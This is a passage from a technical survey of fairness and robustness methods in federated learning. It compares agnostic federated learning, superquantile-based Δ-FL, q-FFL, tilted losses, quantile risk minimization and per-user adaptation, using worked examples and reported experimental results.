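For convex losses, the new method's error bound after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/T^{3/8}$, with about $T^{3/4}$ rounds of communication, while Stochastic-AFL's shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, with $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, both methods have a bound of 0.032 after 1,000 rounds, in which the new method takes 10,000 steps and Stochastic-AFL takes 1,000. In theory, then, the new method needs fewer rounds for a given number of steps but isn't guaranteed to be more accurate for a given number of rounds. In experiments with ten simulated devices, each holding one class of Fashion-MNIST, Deng and colleagues' method reached 50% accuracy on the worst class in fewer rounds than Stochastic-AFL. FedAvg had not reached it after 300 rounds.

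Their method still keeps a separate weight for every client. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, argue that this is unworkable on phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each. They instead keep weights for a small number of domains, such as countries or types of app. In each round, every participating phone sends its updated model, along with its loss and number of examples in each domain. A cryptographic protocol reveals only the totals to the server. The server then multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the domain's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The method needs only one exchange per round, and the additional data are negligible compared with the size of the model.

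They tested this on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, on handwriting, and in a live experiment with Google's Spanish keyboard on 1.5 million phones.

| Task | Domain | Average training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (perplexity) | answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| | questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Handwriting (accuracy, %) | high-school writers | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| | census staff | 86.3 | 84.9 |
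| Spanish keyboard (perplexity) | Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| | other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| | United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |

Ro and colleagues' results are mixed when judged by their objective, which is performance on the worst domain under the new model. On handwriting, the lowest accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9%. On Stack Overflow, the highest perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose by 9.3. Ro and colleagues describe the results as positive because the domain that was hardest under average training improved each time.

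On the Spanish keyboard, the highest perplexity rose from 56.0 to 60.6. Average training had already found a model with a better worst case, so the algorithm can't have been near the minimum it was meant to find. The perplexities outside Argentina are close to those of a model trained on Argentine phones alone (62.2 and 52.8). One possible explanation is that the weight went almost entirely to Argentina and stayed there after other countries had become worse off.

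Neural networks need a different kind of guarantee, because their losses aren't convex. The usual one is a bound on the work needed to reach a point where the objective's slope is at most $\epsilon$. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calculate that the 2020 method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{12}$ rounds, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the rounds by 4,096. Their own algorithm needs $1/\epsilon^4$, which makes the factor 16. They achieve this by replacing the $n$ weights with a single threshold $s$, using the identity

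$$\max_i F_i(w)=\min_s\Big[\,s+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(F_i(w)-s,\,0\big)\Big].$$

With losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, a threshold $s$ of 0.1 gives $0.1+0.1+0.5=0.7$, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the correct maximum, 0.6. Only clients whose losses are above the threshold affect the model. Each client can adjust its own copy of $s$ during its local steps, and the server averages the copies, so $s$ can be updated within a round instead of only between rounds.

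Methods with better bounds did not always perform better. One of Guo and Yang's tasks was to detect toxic comments in four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. FedAvg had an accuracy of 64.2% on the worst group, while the 2020 method, which aims to improve that accuracy, had 63.3%. A softer version of the objective, which penalises uneven weights, reached 69.2%. On a large collection of text from 17 domains, the same soft objective had a worst log-perplexity of 7.93 with plain gradient steps and 3.61 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The optimiser made far more difference there than the choice between average and worst-case training, so a comparison that changes both at once gives little evidence about the objective.

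Other work extends the objective. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) adds a term that stops clients' models from drifting apart during local steps, and reports better worst-case accuracy in fewer rounds. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) adds constraints, such as a safety limit that the model must meet for every client.

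Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, also allow for the chance that a client's sample misrepresents the client. They consider every distribution within a certain distance of each client's sample, and minimise the worst loss over all mixtures of those distributions. The distance can be larger for clients with few examples. They still assume that the deployed population is a mixture of the clients' true distributions, and they tested the method in a simulation of market demand.

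### What the server has to control

The word "agnostic" has a second meaning in this literature. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, use it for plain FedAvg when the server doesn't know how often each client is available. They prove that, for convex losses, FedAvg then converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ to the minimum of a weighted average loss. The weight of client $i$ is

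$$p_i=\sum_{A\ni i}\frac{q(A)}{|A|},$$

where $q(A)$ is the probability that exactly the clients in the set $A$ are available, and $|A|$ is their number. If one phone is always available and another joins it in half the rounds, the first has a weight of $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$ and the second has 0.25.

This theorem supports the premise of Mohri and colleagues, although it isn't about the worst case, because plain averaging commits the engineer to proportions that nobody chose. It also points to a weakness in the worst-case approach. In the follow-up *FedeRage*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) observe that agnostic federated learning presumes a server that "can solicit and weight every client during training". The maximum therefore omits the loss of any phone that never qualifies for training, however badly the model serves its owner.

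Protecting against every mixture can take surprisingly few examples when the learner can draw more from any source. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) shows that about $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of sources, $d$ measures the flexibility of the model class, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess in the worst-case loss. With $d=1{,}000$ and 100 sources, that is $1{,}100/\epsilon^2$, whereas learning each source separately would take about $100{,}000/\epsilon^2$. The saving comes from drawing more examples from the sources where the current model does badly. A group of hospitals could perhaps arrange this, but a phone can't supply more typing on request.

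### When one client dictates the model

A maximum depends only on the client with the largest value, so one extreme client can determine the whole model. This happens in the coin-toss example, where the worst-case model is the same one an engineer would train for client 2 alone. Client 2 benefits from that model, but an appendix to *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a case in which no client benefits from the worst-case model.

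All clients in this example have the same distribution. Points with a positive label fall in the left half of a square 90% of the time, and points with a negative label fall in the right half 90% of the time, so the sensible rule, "left means positive", is right 90% of the time for every client. Suppose that one client has four typical examples and another, by chance, has the same four points with the opposite labels. Any classifier that is right about a point for one client is wrong about it for the other, so its error rates on the two clients add up to 100%, and the larger is at least 50%. The sensible rule has a training error of 100% on the unlucky client, so worst-case training instead selects a rule that is wrong half the time on both.

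Such a client is rare but plausible. The probability that all four of a client's examples are atypical is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, and a phone application can easily have more than 10,000 clients. Guo and Yang also warn about dishonest clients. If the server sets the weights from the losses that clients report, a client could gain influence by exaggerating its loss.

Mohri and colleagues anticipated much of this. They advise against treating each client as a domain when there are many clients, and suggest grouping clients by native language, by app or with a clustering algorithm. Each domain should have many examples and be fairly uniform, but these aims conflict because larger groups are usually more varied. Grouping by country would stop the data from one unusual phone in Argentina from determining the model, but it would also remove the protection for an Argentine whose typing is unusual.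 The guarantee would then cover Argentina's average loss, and would extend to individuals only if each person's data were a mixture of the domains' data.

They also suggest restricting the mixture set, or using prior knowledge to favour likely proportions. Their algorithm in its full form subtracts a penalty for extreme weights from the loss that the second player maximises. If $a_i$ is client $i$'s share of the training examples, the penalty is a constant times

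$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,a)=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(\pi_i-a_i)^2}{a_i},$$

which equals $1/a_i-1$ when all the weight is on client $i$. For a client with four examples out of 40,000, that is 9,999, so the unlucky client in the square would have almost no influence. In the income data, it is about 78 for doctorate holders and 0.013 for everyone else.

Guo and Yang's soft objective has a similar effect but uses a different penalty, so each client's weight is proportional to $\exp(F_i/\mu)$. If three clients have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the third gets 82% of the weight when $\mu$ is 0.2 and 44% when $\mu$ is 1.

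These penalties address the objection only by giving up part of the original guarantee. The $\chi^2$ penalty depends on how many examples a client has, so it limits a small minority with real needs as much as a client of the same size with bad labels. The experiments of Mohri and colleagues allowed every mixture of two or three large domains, so they don't show how much protection a minority would keep under a penalty strong enough to control an outlier.

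## The case for guarding against a limited set of mixtures

Capping each client's weight keeps any one client from dominating the model, and is simpler than adding a penalty. Laguel and colleagues derive such a cap from a limit on how far a new user may differ from the training mixture. Their framework, Δ-FL (pronounced "simplicial FL"), minimises the worst loss over only the mixtures within this cap. Pillutla and colleagues, the same four researchers, later added privacy protection and more comparisons.

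### How closely a user conforms

Suppose that training gives client $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, and that a new user's data are a mixture of clients with weights $\pi_i$. Laguel and colleagues define the user's conformity as the smallest ratio of training weight to user weight:

$$\operatorname{conf}(p_\pi)=\min_i\frac{\alpha_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Conformity is 1 for a user whose proportions match the training mixture, and it falls as the user draws more heavily on any one client. If a user draws on some client at four times the training rate, conformity is at most 1/4. Clients with $\pi_i=0$ are excluded, so omitting a client carries no direct penalty. The definition works this way because Laguel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect every user's data to include something from every training client.

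In the example with three equally weighted clients, the blended user has weights $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$. The ratios are 1.67, 1.67 and 0.56, so this user's conformity is 0.56.

Δ-FL guards against every mixture whose conformity is at least $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1 called the tail threshold. At $\theta=1$ the only such mixture is the training mixture, so the method reduces to average training. With $n$ equally weighted clients, a $\theta$ of $1/n$ or less includes every mixture, and the objective is the same as that of Mohri and colleagues.

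### The worst moderate mixture

A mixture has conformity of at least $\theta$ exactly when $\pi_i\le\alpha_i/\theta$ for every client. If $n$ clients are equally weighted, with $\alpha_i=1/n$, no mixture weight $\pi_i$ can exceed $1/(\theta n)$.

To find the worst mixture under this cap, give the client with the largest loss as much weight as the cap allows. Then do the same for the client with the next largest loss, and continue until the weights add up to one. No permitted mixture can be worse, because any weight taken from these clients would have to go to clients with lower losses. The weight runs out after $\theta n$ clients, so

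$$\max_{\pi_i\le 1/(\theta n)}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_iF_i(w)=\frac{1}{\theta n}\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w),$$

where $H$ contains the $\theta n$ clients with the largest losses. (If $\theta n$ is not a whole number, the last client gets whatever weight is left.) Guarding against all mixtures with conformity of at least $\theta$ is therefore the same as minimising the mean loss of the hardest fraction $\theta$ of clients. This mean is the superquantile, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which investors use to measure their average loss in the worst cases.

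In the three-client example with $\theta=2/3$, the cap is 1/2, and the worst permitted mixture splits its weight equally between clients 2 and 3. The guaranteed loss is

$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6=0.40.$$

The blended user, with a conformity of 0.56, falls outside the set and has a loss of 0.42. Lowering $\theta$ to 1/2 would include this user but also raise the guaranteed loss to 0.47. The guarantee weakens gradually outside the set. If losses are never negative, a user with conformity $c$ below $\theta$ has a loss of at most $\theta/c$ times the guaranteed value. This bound is 0.48 for the blended user.

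The threshold also determines which model results from training. The alternative model in the example had a loss of 0.4 on every client. At $\theta=2/3$, its worst-case loss equals that of the model whose losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Training selects the uneven model at any higher threshold and the even one at any lower threshold.

A limited set doesn't always lead to a moderate model, though. Laguel and colleagues illustrate $\theta=2/3$ with three clients whose data are clouds of points around the corners of a triangle. The model is a single point, and its loss is the squared distance to the data. Average training puts the point at the triangle's centre of gravity, while Δ-FL puts it at the midpoint of the longest side. That midpoint also minimises the largest of the three losses, so guarding against every mixture would have given the same model.

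The cap limits the influence of a client whose four examples all happened to be atypical. With 10,000 clients and $\theta=0.1$, no client can have more than a thousandth of the weight. However, the method still gives more weight to clients with high losses, whatever the cause, and if more than a fraction $\theta$ of clients have bad labels, those clients can make up the whole tail. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, assume that outliers have already been removed, so that the remaining extreme data are worth learning from. They fitted a curve to data in which 80% of the points followed one pattern and 20% another, minimising the mean loss over the tenth of points with the highest losses. This reduced the 95th percentile of the error from 24.0 under ordinary least squares to 17.8, but raised the average error from 7.2 to 10.6.

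### What conformity means for one person

The cap is easy to interpret for a whole population, since at $\theta=1/2$ the guarantee holds as long as no client's share of the data more than doubles. It is much more demanding when applied to one person. With 865 equally weighted training writers and $\theta=1/2$, a new writer is in the set only if their data mix the data of at least 433 training writers. Even the training writers are outside the set if they are all distinct, because each has all the weight on one client and therefore a conformity of 1/865.

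The condition is more plausible if many clients resemble one another. Suppose the 865 writers fall into five equally common styles, and writers who share a style have identical distributions. A new writer with one of these styles is then an equal mixture of 173 training writers, with a conformity of 0.2. An individual's conformity is therefore roughly the share of training clients who are like them. A threshold of 0.5 gives no direct guarantee for anyone whose style only a tenth of the population shares.

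The superquantile also gives a guarantee that doesn't involve mixtures. If the hardest fraction $\theta$ of clients has a mean loss of $v$, at least a fraction $1-\theta$ of clients have a loss of $v$ or less. This should hold approximately for new users too, if they come from the same population and there are enough training clients. The guarantee doesn't specify which users are in the remaining fraction.

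### Training on the tail of each sample

The algorithm adds one step to FedAvg. In each round, the $m$ sampled clients compute the current model's loss on their own data. The server and clients then estimate the loss threshold that separates the fraction $\theta$ of sampled clients with the highest losses from the rest. Clients below this threshold set their weight to zero, so the server averages only the updates from the remaining clients.

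In the original version, clients sent the server their losses, and these could reveal something about their data. Pillutla and colleagues have each client record which interval its loss falls in, at several levels of coarseness, and add random noise. The server receives only the totals, as in Ro and colleagues' method. In a test with 256 random numbers and 64 intervals, a strict privacy setting gave an average error of 0.14, so a server estimating the median might return the 36th or 64th percentile instead. A looser setting reduced the error to 0.03.

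Sampling also introduces a bias, because the hardest clients in a sample are not usually the hardest clients overall. If the server sampled one client per round, that client would always be the whole tail, and the method would become average training. In the three-client example, it would minimise the average, 0.30, instead of the superquantile, 0.40. On average, a sample's superquantile is never larger than the true one, so sampling makes the method put less emphasis on the hardest clients than intended.

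If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the bias is at most $B/\sqrt{\theta m}$. With $\theta=0.5$ and $m=100$, about 50 clients contribute to each round and the bound is $0.14B$. With $\theta=0.1$ and $m=50$, only about five contribute and the bound is $0.45B$. Larger samples reduce this bias, but more rounds don't. To average 50 updates at $\theta=0.1$, the server needs 500 available phones, which may be hard to find at some times of day. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that future work could adjust $\theta$ to the number of phones available.

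Their analysis also assumes that the server samples clients uniformly. Rahimi and Kalogerias drop this assumption in *FedeRage*, where phones join with unknown probabilities and the server averages whatever arrives. Their objective gives a weight of $1-\gamma$ to the mean loss and $\gamma$ to the superquantile. They use the formula

$$\text{superquantile}=\min_s\Big[\,s+\frac{1}{\theta n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(F_i(w)-s,\,0\big)\Big],$$

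which becomes Guo and Yang's formula for the maximum when $\theta=1/n$. They apply it to small batches of examples instead of whole clients, and each client stores one extra number for the threshold $s$, so the server needs no separate step to find it.

This protection can slow training. The bound on the error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $\kappa/\sqrt T$, where $\kappa=(1-\gamma)+\gamma/\theta$. With $\theta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, $\kappa$ is 10, so reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many rounds as training on the mean loss. An equal blend of mean and superquantile ($\gamma=0.5$) lowers $\kappa$ to 5.5 and the factor to about 30. The objective can multiply the weight of any batch by at most $\kappa$, so phones that never take part, whose weight is zero, still have no influence.

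### Raising weights smoothly

Selecting a tail is not the only compromise between the mean and the maximum. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted an idea that network engineers use to share bandwidth. Their objective, q-FFL, raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_w\;\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\alpha_i}{q+1}\,F_i(w)^{q+1}.$$

When training follows the gradient of this objective, each client's influence is proportional to $\alpha_iF_i^q$. The objective is the average loss at $q=0$ and approaches the worst-case objective as $q$ grows. In the three-client example, client 3 has 67% of the influence at $q=1$ and 88% at $q=2$.

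Li and colleagues wanted accuracy to be more uniform across devices without lowering the average. On a vehicle-classification task with sensor-network data, setting $q$ to 5 in q-FFL raised accuracy on the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy on the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and the average barely changed. The worst tenth improved less on the other three tasks. These tests used fresh data from devices that had taken part in training, so they don't show how q-FFL affects new users.

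"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" also compares q-FFL with the worst-case method of Mohri and colleagues on the same income and clothing data. The model trained for average performance classified 66.0% of shirts correctly, compared with 71.4% for the worst-case method and up to 74.7% for q-FFL. q-FFL therefore did better at the worst-case method's aim, perhaps because a smooth objective is easier to minimise. The worst-case method's result varied by about four points between runs.

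A related method uses exponentials instead of powers. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced it for machine learning, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) develops it further. Applied to clients with equal weights, the tilted loss is

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ne^{tF_i(w)}\Big).$$

For the three clients, the tilted loss rises from the mean of 0.30 as $t$ approaches 0 to 0.42 at $t=5$, and approaches the maximum of 0.60 as $t$ grows. Each client's influence is proportional to $e^{tF_i}$, as in Guo and Yang's soft objective with $t=1/\mu$. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) connects the tilted loss to entropic risk, a 1972 measure from decision theory.

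The tilted loss gives a bound for every mixture, but the bound grows with the mixture's distance from the training mixture. The loss on a mixture with weights $\pi_i$ is at most the tilted loss plus $\frac1t\sum_i\pi_i\log(n\pi_i)$. At $t=5$, the added term is 0.03 for the blended user, and the bound is 0.45. For a user identical to one of 1,000 distinct clients, the added term is 1.38, which makes the bound useless if losses can't exceed 1.

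The parameters $q$ and $t$ are harder to interpret than $\theta$. Li and colleagues used values of $q$ from 0.001 to 5 on different tasks, and halving every loss has the same effect on the tilted weights as halving $t$. The weights in Δ-FL depend only on the order of the losses, and $\theta$ is a fraction of clients for any loss function.

### Results on unseen writers and Twitter users

Pillutla and colleagues tested all these objectives on users who had contributed no training data. The handwriting task, EMNIST-62, had 865 training writers and 865 unseen ones in each of five runs. The Sent140 task, classifying tweets as positive or negative, had 438 training accounts and 439 unseen ones. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of a convolutional network on handwriting and a recurrent network on tweets. A tenth of unseen users have error rates above the 90th-percentile figure.

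| Method | Handwriting: mean | Handwriting: 90th percentile | Tweets: mean | Tweets: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.6 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| q-FFL, best $q$ | 16.6 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 48.7 |
| Tilted loss, best $t$ | 15.7 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| "AFL" (q-FFL, $q=10$) | 33.0 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 57.8 |
| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.8$ | 16.1 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.5$ | 15.5 | 23.7 | 33.6 | 50.5 |
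| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.1$ | 16.4 | 25.5 | 52.0 | 86.5 |

On handwriting, Δ-FL at $\theta=0.5$ reduced the 90th percentile of error by 4.8 points compared with FedAvg and had the lowest mean error. It improved results most for writers with fewer than 200 images. Results worsened for the best-served writers, with the 10th percentile of error rising from 6.4% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning each model on the new writer's own images almost eliminated the difference between the methods.

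Some of the improvement may not come from choosing the hardest clients. FedAvg's 90th percentile fell to 26.4% when Pillutla and colleagues ran it with 10 random writers per round instead of 100, although this varied by about two points between runs. The benefit was also much smaller for a linear model. Δ-FL at $\theta=0.5$ lowered that model's 90th percentile from 49.7% to 48.4% but raised its mean from 34.4% to 35.0%.

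Low thresholds are risky, as the results on the tweets show. The mean error at $\theta=0.1$ was 52.0%, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible labels. Pillutla and colleagues attribute this to the sample size, because only about five of the 50 clients contributed to each round. The learning rate may also have been unsuitable, since they tuned it for FedAvg and reused it for every other method. Even $\theta=0.5$ gave worse results than FedAvg on the tweets, while $\theta=0.8$ matched the best competing method at the 90th percentile.

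Pillutla and colleagues conclude that minimising the superquantile works better than minimising the worst client's loss. Their evidence is weak, because the row labelled "AFL" (agnostic federated learning, the algorithm of Mohri and colleagues) reports results for q-FFL with $q=10$. They made this substitution because Li and colleagues had found that q-FFL converged more reliably than AFL and performed similarly. But $q=10$ does not approximate a maximum very closely, since a client with a loss of 0.6 has only about six times the influence of one with a loss of 0.5. The row shows that the substitute did badly under a fixed training budget, which is little evidence about AFL itself.

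The way settings were chosen gave q-FFL and the tilted loss an advantage over Δ-FL. Pillutla and colleagues tried five values of $q$ and eight of $t$, and for each method reported the value with the lowest 90th percentile on the test clients themselves. They reported Δ-FL at all three thresholds. But anyone who now picks $\theta=0.5$ because of the handwriting results gives Δ-FL the same advantage. At $\theta=0.1$, Δ-FL would only have tied with the tilted loss. The experiments also used exact quantiles and no privacy noise.

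A separate simulation that did include the noise used 2,500 artificial clients with different proportions of ten classes. The test clients' proportions were more extreme than those in training. At one privacy setting, the 90th percentile was 55.7% for FedAvg and 52.6% for Δ-FL at $\theta=0.5$, and the means were similar. Stricter privacy hurt Δ-FL more than FedAvg, but Δ-FL still did better in the tail throughout the range tested.

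### Good performance with a chosen probability

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that training for the worst case is too cautious and training for the average is not cautious enough. They treat hospitals, cameras and other sources of data as random draws from a population, and seek a model that performs well on a new source with a chosen probability $\beta$. Training minimises the $\beta$-quantile of the loss across sources, which is the smallest value $v$ such that at least a fraction $\beta$ of sources have a loss of $v$ or less.

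The quantile does not depend on how badly the model does on the remaining sources. Suppose nine clients have a loss of 0.2 and a tenth has a loss of 0.6. The 0.9-quantile is 0.2. If the tenth client's loss were 5, the quantile would still be 0.2, whereas the superquantile at $\theta=0.1$ would rise from 0.6 to 5.

In practice, Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training losses, and the curve extends to losses higher than any mixture of the training clients could produce. For example, a normal distribution fitted to losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on three clients has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.26, so its 0.95-quantile is about 0.74. A model with a loss of 0.7 on all three clients would have an estimated quantile of 0.7, so the method would rank it higher even though it is worse for every client. This ranking makes sense only if differences between the known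 clients suggest that some new clients will be harder than any of them.

Eastwood and colleagues tested models on a source that no mixture of the training sources can reproduce. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. Red digits were low 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test source, so a model that relied on colour failed. Average training scored 27.9% and worst-case training over the two sources scored 29.0%, while quantile training reached 71.4% by relying on shape. A model trained on grey digits scored 72.1%.

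They also tested the method on photographs of wild animals from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. With $\beta=0.9$, the 90th percentile of the loss across new cameras was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for average training and 3.36 for worst-case training. The mean loss was also lower than under average training (0.98 against 1.31), possibly because the new cameras were not a random sample of the same population. On a molecular dataset with over 40,000 test sources, $\beta=0.99$ reduced the largest loss from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The quantiles reported for worst-case training on this dataset are identical to those for the animal photographs, evidently by mistake, so they can't be used for comparison.

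The probability $\beta$ is accurate only if training and deployment sources are independent draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues suggest training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals, then deploying it in all American hospitals. They admit that real hospitals are not independent, because they share funders and suppliers. Even with perfect sampling, if a fixed model's loss is below some value in 90 of 100 hospitals, the corresponding share of all hospitals is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. With ten hospitals, the uncertainty is over nine points.

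### Who chooses the threshold

Laguel and colleagues leave the choice of $\theta$ to the user. The server trains a separate model for each of several thresholds, and the user switches between them with a "tuning knob" on their device. The server can't set the knob because it has no access to the user's data and so can't measure the user's conformity. The user can't measure it either, since that would require knowing the training clients' distributions.

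Even a user who knew their conformity might choose badly, because conformity measures how unusual a user is, not how hard they are to serve. In the three-client example, a user identical to client 1 and a user identical to client 3 both have a conformity of 1/3. If both set the knob to 1/3 and received the model with a loss of 0.4 on every client, the first user's loss would rise by 0.3 and the second's would fall by 0.2.

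Trying the models is more reliable. Pillutla and colleagues let each client pick the model that does best on its local data, and Li and colleagues suggest the same for different values of $q$. This is easy for a keyboard, because the next word the owner types is the correct answer, but a hospital may have to pay experts to label its scans. The comparison also needs a fair amount of data. With 50 labelled examples, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about five points, which is more than the difference between most of the models in the table. Training a model for each threshold also multiplies the computation needed.

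*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) leaves the choice to the model's operator. In its example, an engineer trains a model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. If the engineer refuses to favour any particular mixture, one model is better than another only if it has a lower loss on every mixture. Often neither model is better, as with the even and uneven models above, so more data won't settle the choice. The paper proposes training across the whole range of CVaR levels and letting the doctor set the level at deployment.

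Singh and colleagues also object to Eastwood and colleagues' assumption that sources follow a probability distribution. They argue that this brings back the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same distribution, but applies it to sources instead of individual examples. Their own proposal needs an operator who knows something about the deployment site. A radiologist may know that the local scanners are unusual, but a phone owner has no similar knowledge of how their typing differs from everyone else's.

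## The case for adapting the model to each user

The methods described so far produce one model for everybody, or at most a few for users to choose from. If users' labelling rules differ enough, no single model can predict accurately for all of them, whatever its training objective. The alternative is to let the prediction depend on the user as well as the input.

### Two users with opposite labels

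Suppose two users produce the same inputs equally often, every input has one of two labels, and the users always label the same input differently. Any classifier is then right for exactly one of them on each input, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The error rates also added up to 1 for the client whose four examples had reversed labels by chance, but here the conflict comes from the users' labelling rules rather than a small sample. A classifier that tosses a coin has an error rate of exactly 1/2 on both users, and therefore on every mixture of them. The best possible worst-case guarantee is thus an error rate of 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

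Minimizing average error does no better, because every classifier has the same average error over the two users. More data or more users like these two wouldn't help. But a model given the user's identity could be right every time.

Real people rarely disagree about everything, but even partial disagreement limits a shared model's accuracy. If two users have the same inputs but disagree on a fraction $d$ of them, the model's error rates for the two users add up to at least $d$, so one of those rates is at least $d/2$. For example, if two reviewers disagree about 20% of texts, any shared model has an error rate of at least 10% for one of them. Pillutla and colleagues designed Δ-FL for clients whose inputs differ, and say that large differences in labelling rules require a separate model for each client.

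### Fine-tuning on a user's own labels

The simplest way to get a separate model is to start from the shared one and continue training on the user's examples. Pillutla and colleagues tried this on the unseen writers of EMNIST-62. They split each writer's images in two, trained for ten passes on one part, and measured the error on the other. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Starting model | Mean error: before | Mean error: after | 90th percentile: before | 90th percentile: after |
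|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.7 | 5.4 | 28.4 | 8.7 |
| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.8$ | 16.0 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 8.7 |
| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.5$ | 15.5 | 5.6 | 23.6 | 8.8 |
| Δ-FL, $\theta=0.1$ | 16.1 | 6.2 | 24.6 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning removed the advantage that Δ-FL at $\theta=0.5$ had over FedAvg at the 90th percentile. It also lowered FedAvg's mean error by 11 points, whereas the choice of training objective had changed mean error by about one point. The model trained on the hardest tenth of clients was a slightly worse starting point for fine-tuning, with error 0.7 points higher at both the mean and the 90th percentile. That difference is several times the spread between runs.

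Handwriting benefits this much even though writers mostly agree about which shape is which letter, because some shapes are ambiguous among 62 classes. A plain vertical stroke could be a one, a lowercase L or a capital I, and only the writer's habits show which it is. Fine-tuning also lets a small network specialize in one style. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it is stronger evidence for adaptation in general than for differences in labelling rules.

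Each user has to supply labelled examples and enough computing power to train on them. The median writer in this dataset had 179 labelled images in total. The user's device also has to store its own version of the model, but the examples never have to leave the device.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Many users provide no labels, but their inputs may still reveal something about how they would label. For example, a reviewer who gushes about everything may well use five stars differently from one who writes in clipped sentences. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a model can gain from a description $m$ of the user, such as a sample of unlabelled texts. The paper uses "posterior drift" to mean that the best prediction for the same input varies substantially between users.

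They compare three error rates, each the lowest possible given certain information. $R_{\text{pool}}$ is for a model that sees only the input, $R_{\text{DI}}$ for one that also sees $m$ ("DI" stands for "domain-informed"), and $R_{\text{full}}$ for one that knows the user's whole distribution. More information can't hurt an ideal predictor, so

$$R_{\text{pool}}\ge R_{\text{DI}}\ge R_{\text{full}}.$$

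How large the first gap is depends on how often the description changes the best prediction, and on how much each change matters. Let the margin be the difference in probability between the likeliest label and the runner-up, given both $x$ and $m$. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two descriptions drawn independently for the same input lead to different best predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$, then

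$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

If the two users with opposite labels are equally common and the description identifies them, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1/2. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1/4, and the actual gain is 1/2. If the margin is 0.4 and predictions conflict a tenth of the time, the guaranteed gain is only two percentage points.

The second gap, between $R_{\text{DI}}$ and $R_{\text{full}}$, is the extra risk due to an incomplete description. It reaches its maximum for the two opposite users. They produce the same inputs equally often, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, and $R_{\text{DI}}$ is 1/2 while $R_{\text{full}}$ is 0. Adapting without labels therefore works only if users who label differently also write, photograph or scan differently.

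If one labelling rule works for every user, a description of the user can't lower the error of an ideal predictor, though it may help a limited one. Suppose that one group's inputs run from 0 to 2 and are positive above 1, while another's run from 4 to 6 and are positive above 5. A flexible model can learn both thresholds from the inputs alone, but a model with a single threshold needs the group as an extra input. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they classified photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Adding a description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small image model, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a larger one of the same family.

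### Twenty more reviews by the same person

Zhu and colleagues' main test with unseen users was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The training set had 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set had 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. For each prediction, the model received the review and 20 others by the same person, without their ratings. They trained the model by minimising average loss, as usual, so the extra text was the only change from ordinary training.

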